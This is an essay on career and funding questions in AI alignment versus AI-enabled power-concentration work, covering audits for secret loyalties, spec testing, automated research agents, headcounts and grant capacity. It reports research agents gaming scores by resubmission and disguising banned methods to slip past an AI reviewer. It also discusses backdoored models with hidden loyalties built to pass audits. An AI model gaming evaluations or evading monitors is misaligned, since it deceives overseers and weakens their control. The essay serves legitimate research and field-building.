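80,000 Hours also suggests looking for weaknesses in the text of model specs, to check that companies aren't training AI to help with power grabs. A tester might imagine a head of government asking an AI agent to draft legal grounds for postponing an election, then check what the agent should do under the spec. The spec might not cover the case, or it might clearly require the wrong response. A political scientist could find either fault without writing any code.

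The tester would then have to run the model, because it might not follow its spec. The tester would generate thousands of variations on the request, score the answers, and check whether the model behaves differently when a request looks like a test. Alignment researchers ordinarily have the skills to do this.

Training a model to follow the law takes the same steps as training it not to be sycophantic, with a different target. Okamoto and colleagues found that written instructions aren't enough to ensure compliance, so developers may need to train for it. An engineer would collect lawful and unlawful orders, train the model to carry out the lawful ones and refuse the others, test it on orders it hadn't seen, and check that it still did its lawful work. The big difference is that most people can tell when a chatbot is agreeing with a false statement, but it may take an experienced lawyer to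 say whether a ministry can order a particular search. If engineers are already waiting for a lawyer to label cases, adding another engineer won't help much.

### When one audit serves both fields

An audit can catch a model's hidden goal whether it is accidental or deliberate. 80,000 Hours thinks alignment audits reduce the risks of both AI takeover and power concentration, because they make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat such tampering as a national security problem and include foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers. They recommend the same four defences against all of them: secure infrastructure, audits of training data, audits of models, and monitoring of deployed systems on the assumption that some are compromised.

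Secret loyalties are harder to find than accidental misalignment in one way, because the person hiding one can study the auditor's methods beforehand and prepare the model to pass. Davidson says few researchers have seriously studied this harder case. But *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty to a specific principal gives defenders an advantage they don't have with accidental misalignment. An auditor could list the people and organisations with the motive and the means, then test for each, instead of looking for every goal a model might have. Lamerton and Roger's results support this only weakly, since their auditors still missed most loyalties when they knew the principal.

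Who receives the audit also matters. A company's own safety team can report accidental misalignment to the chief executive, who will usually want to fix it. But if the model is loyal to the chief executive, reporting that to them is useless or worse. An audit serves both fields only when the auditor can report to someone else, which again calls for corporate-governance experts.

Employers' requirements are fairly direct evidence that the technical skills overlap. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes a stream of the fellowship that works on secret loyalties. MATS asks applicants for machine-learning research and engineering, experience with AI coding agents, and some familiarity with threat modelling, but not for law or politics. The mentors' careers also span both fields. Kwon worked on language models at LG and on machine-learning safety at MIT before doing AI governance and then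 threat modelling with Forethought. Lamerton founded Formation Research to reduce power concentration, and its current agenda consists of machine-learning experiments.

Some of these posts could be in government. Banerjee and Aarne want American research agencies to recruit three programme managers, for detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use. The managers would presumably be amplifiers who could judge a machine-learning proposal.

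The two fields therefore draw on the same pool of talent for audits, specification testing and law-following training, but on largely separate pools for most other power-concentration work. Researchers can run experiments and measure progress on audits for secret loyalties nearly as well as they can on alignment, which weakens the argument for preferring alignment because it is more tractable. But the two fields also compete for the same iterators, so a new grant for secret-loyalty research might only move people over from alignment. How much alignment would lose depends on the project. It would lose little if they built a better general auditing tool, because alignment researchers could use it too.

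### AI systems as alignment researchers

Both fields may soon need fewer people to run experiments. Chen and colleagues had agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 run the sycophancy loop and similar loops for nine other failures, such as deception and power seeking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again.

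For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test with a maximum of 100% would score 0.5. The program combined three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which lowers the overall score of a method that does badly on one of them. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

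The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting processors, and one person working for eight hours $1,200.

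The comparison wasn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it was. The people had one attempt and never saw its score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's other abilities, so the human baseline was low. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model the agents used.

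Another result may matter more for careers. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. So for problems with good tests, a person's opinion about which method to try first may already be worth little.

But people chose the ten failures, and selected and checked the tests. The agents also had to be monitored for cheating, which Chen and colleagues caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases involved agents resubmitting the same method in the hope that chance would raise its score. A few agents tried to disguise a banned method to get it past the AI system that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues think the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on high scores could do much more damage.

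### Where the agents failed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions as they would a conference submission.

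The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, never received an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

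Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, most of the same faults appeared. They plan to test newer models, which could do better.

The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain why one set succeeded and the other failed. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a number to increase, while Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs a question and let them decide what would count as an answer. That difference is close to the one between iterating and connecting, though good iterators also know when to abandon a method.

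Employers expect something similar. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who still mostly wanted iterators. But most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, and they expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution in two to five years. They already found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools, because juniors tended to accept badly designed code. These are opinions, and MATS hasn't systematically checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

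If the employers are right, the ability to carry out someone else's experiments is becoming less valuable for newcomers to alignment and secret-loyalty research, while the ability to turn a vague worry into a test that agents can't easily game is becoming more valuable. The total number of researchers could still rise or fall. If experiments take less work, a team might do the same research with fewer people, or might find so many more projects worthwhile that it hires more. Neither study measured the effect on headcount.

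Auditing for secret loyalties will probably split in the same way. AuditBench already has an AI investigator and a score, so agents could plausibly improve the tools with little help. But a person planting a real loyalty would have read about those tools, and the auditors would not know the right answer in advance. A company might also hesitate to rely on one AI system's judgment that another is trustworthy, particularly if the same developer had built both.

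### Is legal and policy work going the same way?

Chen and Kirgis and their colleagues tested only machine-learning research, so any comparison with law and politics is an inference. Some legal tasks look easy to automate. An AI system could search a defence bill for every provision on autonomous weapons, or compare fifty state laws on government surveillance, and a lawyer could check a sample of the results. These tasks don't need long training runs, so they might go faster than alignment research. Junior lawyers and policy researchers also do this sort of work.

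Choices about what the law should say are harder to test. An alignment agent can find out in half an hour whether a method worked, but a rule about who may command military AI might not get a serious test until a constitutional crisis. Without a quick and reliable score, an agent can't improve by trying hundreds of versions. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were also bad at judging whether a problem was adequately solved, which would be a serious weakness in drafting a statute.

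Politics also depends on knowledge that people don't write down. According to MATS, policy employers value direct experience of timing, bureaucracy and relationships across party lines, and think candidates can't get it from reading alone. An AI system that learns mostly from text would presumably have some of the same difficulty. MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so its findings on policy employers are weaker evidence than its findings on iterators.

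No matter what AI can do, the law reserves some powers for human beings, who have something to lose. The US Constitution requires a member of the House of Representatives to be at least 25 years old and a citizen, and Delaware law requires every company director to be a natural person. A witness before Congress can go to prison for lying under oath. Officials grant a security clearance after investigating someone's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and can revoke it.

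AI could do the work around a legally protected post. A senator has to cast the vote, but AI could write the briefing, the amendment and the speech. There are also few protected posts, and automation won't create more of them. Congress has 535 voting members however many staff they employ. Automation could therefore make an experienced legislator, director or cleared official more valuable to power-concentration work while reducing the need for junior analysts.

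One reason to be cautious about replacing those analysts is that, like soldiers, they can refuse to go along with a power grab. If a committee used a company's own model to oversee that company, a secret loyalty in the model could also bias the oversight. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. A committee that followed this advice would still need a staff member who could tell whether the tools worked.

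## People and money in each field

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed recent count. AI safety includes governance, computer security and testing models for dangerous abilities, as well as alignment. Estimates for AI-enabled power concentration range from about a dozen people to a few dozen. The gap is almost certainly real, but counting methods account for part of it.

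### How many people work on AI safety?

Staff numbers are usually given in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time worker or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same. The September 2025 count estimated 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The researcher found organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then guessed how many people at each one worked on safety from its website, staff profiles and publications. The total is therefore the sum of more than a hundred informed guesses, though neither field has anything closer to a measurement.

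The researcher published the count in two places. One version gives 620 FTEs at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones, while the other gives 604 and 500. Readers had noticed errors, including an organisation listed twice, and the researcher promised corrections. The version with 604 probably includes some of them. Because the inputs are guesses, the difference of 16 hardly matters.

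The count's omissions matter more. It is based on safety organisations, so it misses people who do similar work at universities or companies without calling it safety. One reader said their own research centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed, and thought the count also missed many Chinese groups. The count is also too high in places. It lists 25 FTEs at a Cambridge institute, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the institute's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

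The omissions are probably larger. A tracker of research papers lists 954 on AI safety in 2026, of which only 150 involved a safety organisation or funder that it follows. Many of the others presumably came from people the count would miss, though some of those people may work on safety only occasionally. Another reader noticed that the researcher's revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. This is an opinion based on a pattern in the revisions.

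The researcher also estimated yearly growth of about 21% in technical FTEs and 30% in non-technical ones. These rates are less reliable than the headcounts. The researcher didn't know how large each organisation used to be, so they assumed it had always been its current size. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in the data for 2010, the year it opened. This assumption overstates the field's early size and understates its growth. The 30% also comes from a straight-line trend, in which the field gains the same number of people every year. Its percentage growth therefore falls over time, so 30% can only be some kind of average.

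Comparing the count with the same researcher's 2022 estimate of 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs gives another estimate of growth, about 26% a year for technical work and 71% a year for non-technical work. Both rates are probably too high, because the later count includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

No complete count for 2026 seems to exist. Someone who collected public writing about AI safety hiring that April listed a reliable headcount among the missing information. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a newer figure for four companies. Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, found 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

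In the September 2025 count, Anthropic had only 40 technical FTEs, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 85 in total. Glass.ai used a much wider definition, so hiring probably explains little of the difference. Its count included staff who keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, temporary fellows, and outsiders in schemes that pay for reports of software flaws. Even so, all three companies told Mint's columnist that Glass.ai's figures were too low, and declined to provide their own. Replacing the 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the technical total from about 600 to about 890, but the result would mix two definitions of safety.

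### How many people work on power concentration?

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on AI-enabled power concentration, and that even fewer do so full-time. The researcher who mapped the field in 2026 thinks perhaps a dozen people work on it full-time. The two estimates are compatible, but both are opinions given without a list of people or their hours.

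Comparing the number of people working on power concentration with the AI safety count requires a guess about how much the part-timers work. Suppose 36 people work on power concentration, 12 of them full-time and 24 for a quarter of their time. That makes 18 full-time equivalents, so technical AI safety would be about 33 times as large.

It isn't obvious which organisations belong in the field, and two lists of them have only Forethought in common. 80,000 Hours lists six that have worked on the problem or are interested in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. The 2026 map lists Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, which is the mapmaker's own group.

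The estimated size of the power-concentration field depends heavily on the counting method. The September 2025 count lists five of these organisations, with 49 FTEs in total. That total is a poor estimate of the field's size, because 29 of the FTEs are at Apollo and Redwood, which mostly do other safety research. But a careless count by organisation could easily produce a similar number. Even if the field had 49 FTEs, technical AI safety would be about twelve times as large, so definitions can't explain the whole gap.

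The headcounts for the two fields also overlap. In the September 2025 count, Forethought's eight FTEs are listed under non-technical AI safety and Formation Research's two under technical AI safety, so adding "a few dozen" to 1,100 would count some people twice. Someone who builds tools for finding hidden goals in models would normally count as an AI safety researcher, even if the tools turned out to be most useful against a coup.

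Both estimates cover only people who focus on AI as a cause of concentrated power. They exclude the many people who work on concentrated power in general, such as competition lawyers, election monitors, inspectors general and scholars of military coups. This is reasonable for measuring deliberate effort on a specific risk, but it leaves out a lot of the protection against that risk. For example, a judge who would block an unlawful order to deploy armed drones reduces the risk even if they have never heard of the field.

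Suppose 50,000 people protect checks and balances for a living, and 0.2% of their work happens to guard against AI-enabled power concentration. That would be equivalent to 100 people working full-time, several times the number who work on the problem directly. The 50,000 and the 0.2% are invented, and nobody has measured the real numbers. Alignment also has contributors who aren't in its direct headcount, since many engineers make AI products follow instructions more reliably for purely commercial reasons.

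Funders disagree about which projects belong in the field. Longview Philanthropy says that defences against extreme power concentration need not be specific to AI, because many checks and balances work against any kind of threat. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, a call for grant proposals, discouraged projects that only strengthen existing mechanisms. A programme to train inspectors general might therefore suit Longview but not the Future of Life Institute.

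### How much money is there, and how many posts would it pay for?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, opened this call in 2024 and offered up to $4 million. It expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000, for up to three years. It has since allocated the money to 13 projects, but its page doesn't list the total. If it kept to those limits, it awarded between $1.3 million and $4 million.

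Some of this money went to problems broader than a small group gaining lasting power. For example, OpenMined received a grant to build a system that lets news organisations and other data owners charge AI companies for each query, which has more to do with market bargaining power. Formation Research received a grant to forecast how power structures could become permanently fixed, which is close to the core of the subject.

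In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme (presumably this one), but said that more money was available privately. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call added a second. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible for successful projects. It also offered individuals about three months of support while they moved into the field.

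Longview Philanthropy has named no recipients on the page for its call and has given no total budget. Some awards may never become public, because Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors so that those funds can support confidential projects. It directed more than $50 million in 2025 across AI, nuclear weapons and other risks, while its public fund received $1.5 million. Longview could therefore pay for a large programme on power concentration, though it may not choose to.

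AI safety as a whole has much more funding. One grantmaker estimates that funders give it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research alone runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, nine times the maximum the Future of Life Institute offered for its whole programme. AI companies also pay their own safety staff. If the 373 people Glass.ai found cost only $200,000 each per year, the total would be about $75 million a year, and the real figure is probably much higher.

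The table converts grants into posts by assuming that employing one person for a year costs $200,000, including salary, payroll taxes, office space and administration. This figure is illustrative, so the table also uses half and double that cost. A junior university researcher might cost less, and a senior machine-learning engineer could cost more.

| Money | Person-years at $100,000 | Person-years at $200,000 | Person-years at $400,000 |
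|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's programme, at its $4 million maximum | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| One year of a Longview grant at the low end, $100,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One year of a Longview grant at the high end, $2 million | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood, $36 million | 360 | 180 | 90 |

A person-year covers one person's work for only one year, so if the Future of Life Institute's grantees spread $4 million evenly over three years, they could employ fewer than seven people at a time. The figures also assume that all the money pays for staff, but technical projects need computing power too, which may help explain why Redwood's grant looks so large. At $200,000 per person per year, the grant would pay for the ten FTEs listed for Redwood in the September 2025 count for 18 years, so Redwood presumably has higher costs, more staff or plans to grow.

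In a field this small, a few grants could quickly change the headcount. If Longview made ten grants averaging $500,000 a year, they would pay for 25 people, about twice the dozen who may now work on power concentration full-time. But the field would grow by fewer than 25 people, because some of the money would go to people already in it. Nobody has published a growth rate for power-concentration work, and a single round of grants could make last year's rate useless for predicting next year's.

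### Does a small headcount mean the field could use more people?

A small headcount is decent evidence of neglect. Adding one full-time person to a field of 18 FTEs would increase its effort by 5.6%, compared with about 0.17% in a field of 600. If the most useful tasks get done first, the field of 18 probably has more of them left. The large number of people who work on power in general weakens this argument, since they may already have done some of those tasks for other reasons.

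Whether the field could use more people depends on why it has only a few dozen. Perhaps few people have heard of the problem, or many would like to work on it but can't find anyone to pay them. In both cases, more effort or money could help a lot. But the field might also be small because nobody has worked out what most newcomers should do, or because capable people looked at the problem and decided they couldn't make progress. We can't tell from the headcount which of these explanations apply.

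There is also no normal size for a field. The Apollo programme took about 400,000 people to put astronauts on the Moon, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone. Vastly more people work on climate change than on AI safety, which shows that society has put less effort into AI safety, but not how many people AI safety needs. Similarly, comparing the number of people working on power concentration with the number working on alignment doesn't show how many people power concentration needs.

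Information about grant applications would be more helpful. The Future of Life Institute said the number of grants would depend on how many promising applications it received. If it awarded only $1.3 million of the $4 million, it probably ran out of good proposals. If it awarded the full amount, it may have turned good ones away, which would suggest that money was the limit. Longview could answer this for 2026 by publishing how many proposals it rejected only because its budget ran out. Even a shortage of good proposals in 2024 would be weak evidence about today, because Forethought didn't publish its main report on AI-enabled coups until 2025.

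80,000 Hours believes there is far more work to do than there are people doing it, but also warns that few jobs exist. Both can be true because a project can be useful without having anyone to fund or supervise it. 80,000 Hours adds that so few people have tried anything that it's hard to tell what works. More people could help to find out, but they could also do harm. Detailed research on how someone might seize power could give ideas to people who want to do it, and loud warnings could lead each side to try to act first. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to work on something else if they lack good judgement about such risks and have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback.

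## What limits the number of newcomers a field can use

A newcomer needs a funded post, a supervisor and something useful to do. A field that runs out of any one of these can't use more people, however much it has of the other two. Its absorptive capacity for a year, *A*, is therefore roughly the smallest of three numbers:

A = min(J, s·k·N, T)

- *J* is the number of new posts that employers can pay for and are willing to fill.
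- *s·k·N* is the number of newcomers whom the present staff can supervise. *N* is the number of staff, *s* is the share of them able to supervise, and *k* is how many newcomers each supervisor can take in a year.
- *T* is the number of newcomers whom the field's defined tasks would keep busy. A task is defined if somebody could hand it over and later tell whether the newcomer had done it well.

Nobody has measured all three limits (funded posts, defined tasks and supervision) for alignment or power-concentration work. Rough guesses can still keep a funder from spending money on the wrong one. If a field has 50 funded posts and 50 defined tasks but can supervise only 8 newcomers, doubling the number of posts would not let it take on any more.

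### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a third of a field's staff can supervise (*s* = 1/3) and that each supervisor takes two newcomers a year (*k* = 2). A field of 12 people then has 4 supervisors and can take 8 newcomers a year. A field of 40 can take about 27, and a field of 600 can take 400. The first two sizes are close to published opinions about how many people work on power concentration, and the third is close to the 2025 count of technical AI safety staff.

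*k* is a guess, but there is one real ratio to compare it with. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that the fellowship places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. If *k* were 1.2, the three fields could take about 5, 16 and 240 newcomers. A fellowship project typically lasts only about three months, so a full-time employee would need more supervision than a fellow. But many mentors presumably fit fellows around another job, and someone whose main job was management could supervise more than two people.

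With *s* = 1/3 and *k* = 2, a field can add two thirds of its own size in the first year, but it can't keep growing that fast because hardly any newcomers can supervise as soon as they arrive. Suppose newcomers need three years of experience, after which a third of them become supervisors, and nobody leaves. A field of 12 people starts with 4 supervisors, who take 8 newcomers a year for three years, bringing the field to 36 people. After five years it has 68, and growth eventually settles at about 36% a year. If a third of newcomers could supervise immediately, the field would grow by 67% a year, reaching 56 people after three years and 154 after five.

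The share of staff who can supervise also falls until the first newcomers are ready to supervise. In this example it drops from a third to a ninth after three years, because there are still only 4 supervisors among 36 people. Applying the initial value of *s* to the larger headcount would predict 24 newcomers in the fourth year, but the field could take only about 13.

Supervisors' expertise also has to match the work. If three of the four supervisors in the smallest field were machine-learning researchers and the other was a lawyer, the field could take six technical newcomers and two lawyers, but not eight lawyers, even if it had posts and tasks for all of them. Power-concentration work needs so many kinds of expertise that a single total for the whole field may overstate how many newcomers it can take in most of them.

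A shortage of supervisors mostly limits how many junior people a field can use. Experienced people who can choose a problem and work on it alone don't take up a supervisor's time, and they may be able to supervise others. For example, a former committee lawyer who starts drafting rules for military AI could supervise two junior lawyers almost immediately. Hiring one senior person can therefore do more to ease the shortage than training several beginners.

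### Alignment has many fellows and few supervisors

The best public evidence on supervision comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025. Technical organisations said that, even when they had money, a shortage of senior people who could supervise and mentor others was a major obstacle to growth. Each senior researcher could take only a limited number of juniors before the quality of mentoring fell, and an organisation that grew too fast risked overwhelming its existing staff.

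When nobody has time to train junior researchers, employers become extremely selective. The safest choice is someone who can set their own direction and contribute immediately. A bad hire also does more harm when supervision is scarce, because time spent on one person isn't available for another. MATS found that employers therefore put the most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trust. Employers considered either one better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

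Fellowships matter so much for getting hired partly because they give employers months to watch someone work. But they also produce far more candidates than the illustrative supervision limit would allow. A spring 2026 review of published hiring evidence projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from AI safety research fellowships during the year, more than three times the 600 or so technical staff counted in 2025. If 80% of 2,000 graduates wanted to stay, 1,600 people would be looking for work in a field that could supervise 400.

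The 80% figure comes from MATS, which reports that this share of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. MATS is unusually prestigious, and the review's author doubts that other programmes do much better. Some fellowships are also short or remote, and one person may complete several. So there are probably fewer than 1,600 serious candidates, but even 800 would be too many for the supervisors.

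Fellowships are also hard to get into, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a guide updated in September 2026, notes that far more people apply than organisations have room for.

A low acceptance rate is weak evidence about how many people a field could use, though. The same person may apply to ten programmes, and AI has made applications much quicker to write. The spring 2026 review also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Those fellowships were limited by the organisers' standard, or by their ability to recognise who met it. An organiser who reads thousands of applications can't spend long on each, so some good candidates are probably rejected more or less at random.

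The number of people who offer to supervise also complicates the apparent shortage of supervisors. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for its winter 2026 programme, so willing mentors weren't scarce. Either the programme had too few places for them, or MATS thought most of them weren't good enough. If the second explanation is right, *s* depends on how good a supervisor has to be, just as the amount of investment a country can absorb depends on what return the investor will accept.

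A lack of posts can also limit newcomers, even where supervisors are available. MATS found that some larger, well-established organisations could have taken more people, but internal headcount rules prevented it. Alignment as a whole may still be short of supervisors, even if headcount rules limit hiring at a few of its largest employers.

MATS's interviewees suggested, among other changes, a four-week work trial, which would let an employer assess four or five times as many candidates as a full fellowship. They also suggested that each fellow's mentor complete a standard evaluation of qualities such as independence and research taste. Both changes would help employers pick people who need little supervision. They would not directly add supervisors, though finding such people sooner might produce supervisors sooner.

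The supervisor shortage is plausible and several people describe it, but nobody has measured *s* or *k*. MATS describes its study as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. MATS also trains researchers, so it has some interest in how people see the shortage. The spring 2026 review reaches the same conclusion about supervisors but relies heavily on MATS's publications, so the two are not independent. BlueDot, another training organisation, reported something similar.

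### For policy, nobody has published the numbers

The spring 2026 review found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance and policy. Its best guess is that their combined number of graduates is in the mid-hundreds each year. At least a few of these programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because they couldn't find enough applicants who met their basic requirements.

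According to the review, there is almost no public information about whom policy organisations want to hire. The most comprehensive public account its author could find dates from 2023, when organisations mainly wanted researchers who could develop their own agenda. Newer, unpublished information suggests demand for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and policy. The author, who had been in the field for four months, was less certain about policy than about any other part of the review.

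The quiet is therefore not evidence that policy needs few people, or that it needs many. We know a little more about supervision. MATS heard that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive, and that they need mentors and internships in government to learn. A machine-learning fellow can work with a mentor on another continent, but someone learning how a committee amends a bill usually has to be in the same city as the committee. Policy newcomers may also need a particular citizenship or a law degree. These requirements divide the field into small pools, so an available supervisor in Brussels doesn't help a newcomer in Washington.

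Unlike alignment, policy can draw on thousands of people in legislatures and government agencies who already know how to supervise junior staff, even if they have never heard of AI-enabled power concentration. If they count as supervisors, some policy work could take on many more newcomers than the number of specialists suggests. These supervisors can teach someone to draft a statute, but probably can't tell them which powers of a future AI system the statute needs to cover.

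### The people who make other people's work possible

AI safety organisations also say they lack generalists, meaning people who run operations, manage projects, organise training programmes and recruit staff. This shortage affects the formula through its other limits. An organisation without a good head of operations may have the money for five researchers but nobody to recruit them, pay them and arrange office space, so *J* is lower than its funding would allow. A research manager who takes over planning and feedback from a senior scientist raises *k*.

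Research managers are especially hard to find, according to the spring 2026 review, even though they don't need to be great researchers. Most training isn't aimed at them. Of the more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships counted in 2025, only 3 were for people who didn't want to do research.

The field has plenty of applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. But employers say they usually have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't know the field. They can hire an accountant from outside the field, but they want the person who runs a fellowship to understand which research matters.

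Some of this may be a problem with hiring rather than supply. One senior professional described going through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several experienced people trying to enter the field thought employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. If so, some of the posts counted in *J* are funded but not really available.

Employers also disagree about how much a newcomer has to learn. In eight interviews with people at AI safety organisations, several participants said that a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most generalist jobs in weeks. One reader suspected that people who say this have low standards. A small research organisation said that hiring generalists wasn't one of its main problems, because it had just filled a post through a personal recommendation. Eight interviews are too few to establish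 how widespread the shortage of generalists is.

The number of grantmakers limits how much of the available money turns into jobs. One grantmaker estimates that between 30 and 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants. In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a manager at Coefficient Giving says that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, the manager says, that money usually goes unspent for another year. At an illustrative $200,000 per person per year, $30 million would pay for 150 people for a year.

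Coefficient could hire more beginners as grantmakers, and some of its most productive staff joined straight from university. But it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers, so the shortage of grantmakers is also partly due to a shortage of supervisors.

Some readers of the post were not convinced. One named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to give away millions. If that works, Coefficient could copy it. Another assumed about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, and thought this should be manageable, particularly since many of those people work for companies and don't need grants.

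Coefficient's staff replied that they spend much less time answering applications than working out what the field lacks, designing an organisation to fill the gap and persuading somebody to run it. They also said that the ratio should count the people who could work on AI safety if they had funding, rather than those who already do. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Funders can move money to existing organisations fairly quickly if they accept less scrutiny of grants. Grantmakers are most clearly needed where the organisation doesn't exist yet, as in much of power-concentration work.

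80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* agrees that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are too few people to direct it. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so this isn't independent confirmation. *What's wrong with grantmaking* makes the stronger claim that no philanthropic field this young, with so little capacity to absorb money, has successfully directed such a large inflow.

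It also suggests having specialists diagnose what the field needs and design the projects. At present an applicant has to do both and propose themselves as the person for the job, and the grantmaker has to judge all three at once. Under the suggested arrangement, the grantmaker would only have to decide whether the applicant could carry out the plan. This would turn vague needs into defined tasks and reduce the work behind each grant, so it could raise both *T* and *J*.

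Funders are also looking for people to start organisations. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, lists Project Tailwind, a call for founders launched in September 2026. A good founder could create jobs, supervision and tasks, but one who has never managed anyone may just add another organisation looking for senior staff.

### Which limit does power-concentration work reach first?

80,000 Hours warns that few jobs exist and says there are no interventions yet that it would feel confident directing lots of people towards. The first statement is about *J* and the second is largely about *T*. Both are opinions, though from an organisation that advises people on careers.

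The researcher who mapped the field in 2026 puts more weight on the shortage of clear tasks. He reports that most people he meets agree the problem is large and neglected, but many aren't sure what to do about it. His explanation fits the policy areas that have been named but barely developed. It fits audits for secret loyalties less well, because published agendas now list experiments that a machine-learning researcher could start.

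Which limit a field reaches first probably differs by type of work. For technical work on secret loyalties and for the better-defined legal questions, jobs seem likely to run out first. For vaguer work, such as redesigning the tax system of a state that depends on AI companies, there may be no defined task to give a newcomer, even if a funder would pay them.

Money could quickly change this. In the example with 12 staff, the field can supervise 8 newcomers. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1.6 million a year, less than a single grant at the top of Longview Philanthropy's usual range. So one or two large grants could raise *J* above the number the existing staff can supervise. After that, another grant for junior posts would achieve little, and a grant to bring in an experienced lawyer or official would achieve more.

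A form linked from the 80,000 Hours profile suggests that supervision is already scarce. Forethought runs the form for anyone who wants to work on the problem. Forethought passes on expressions of interest and can sometimes help with funding or mentorship, but it won't reply to everyone. Nobody has published how many people have filled in the form, or how many of them seemed capable of good work. Those numbers would help show whether the field is turning away people it could use.

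The shortage of generalists also affects a small field more than a large one. If one of 4 supervisors has to spend the year on recruitment, accounts and grant reports, the field can take 6 newcomers instead of 8, whereas losing one supervisor would barely change how many newcomers a field of 600 could take.

### Some work could make things worse

So far the formula counts a newcomer as useful if they have a post, a supervisor and a task, even if their work increases the risk. Newcomers could increase it by giving plotters ideas or setting off a scramble for power. 80,000 Hours also warns that campaigners might provoke people who stand to gain from concentrated power into organising against safeguards.

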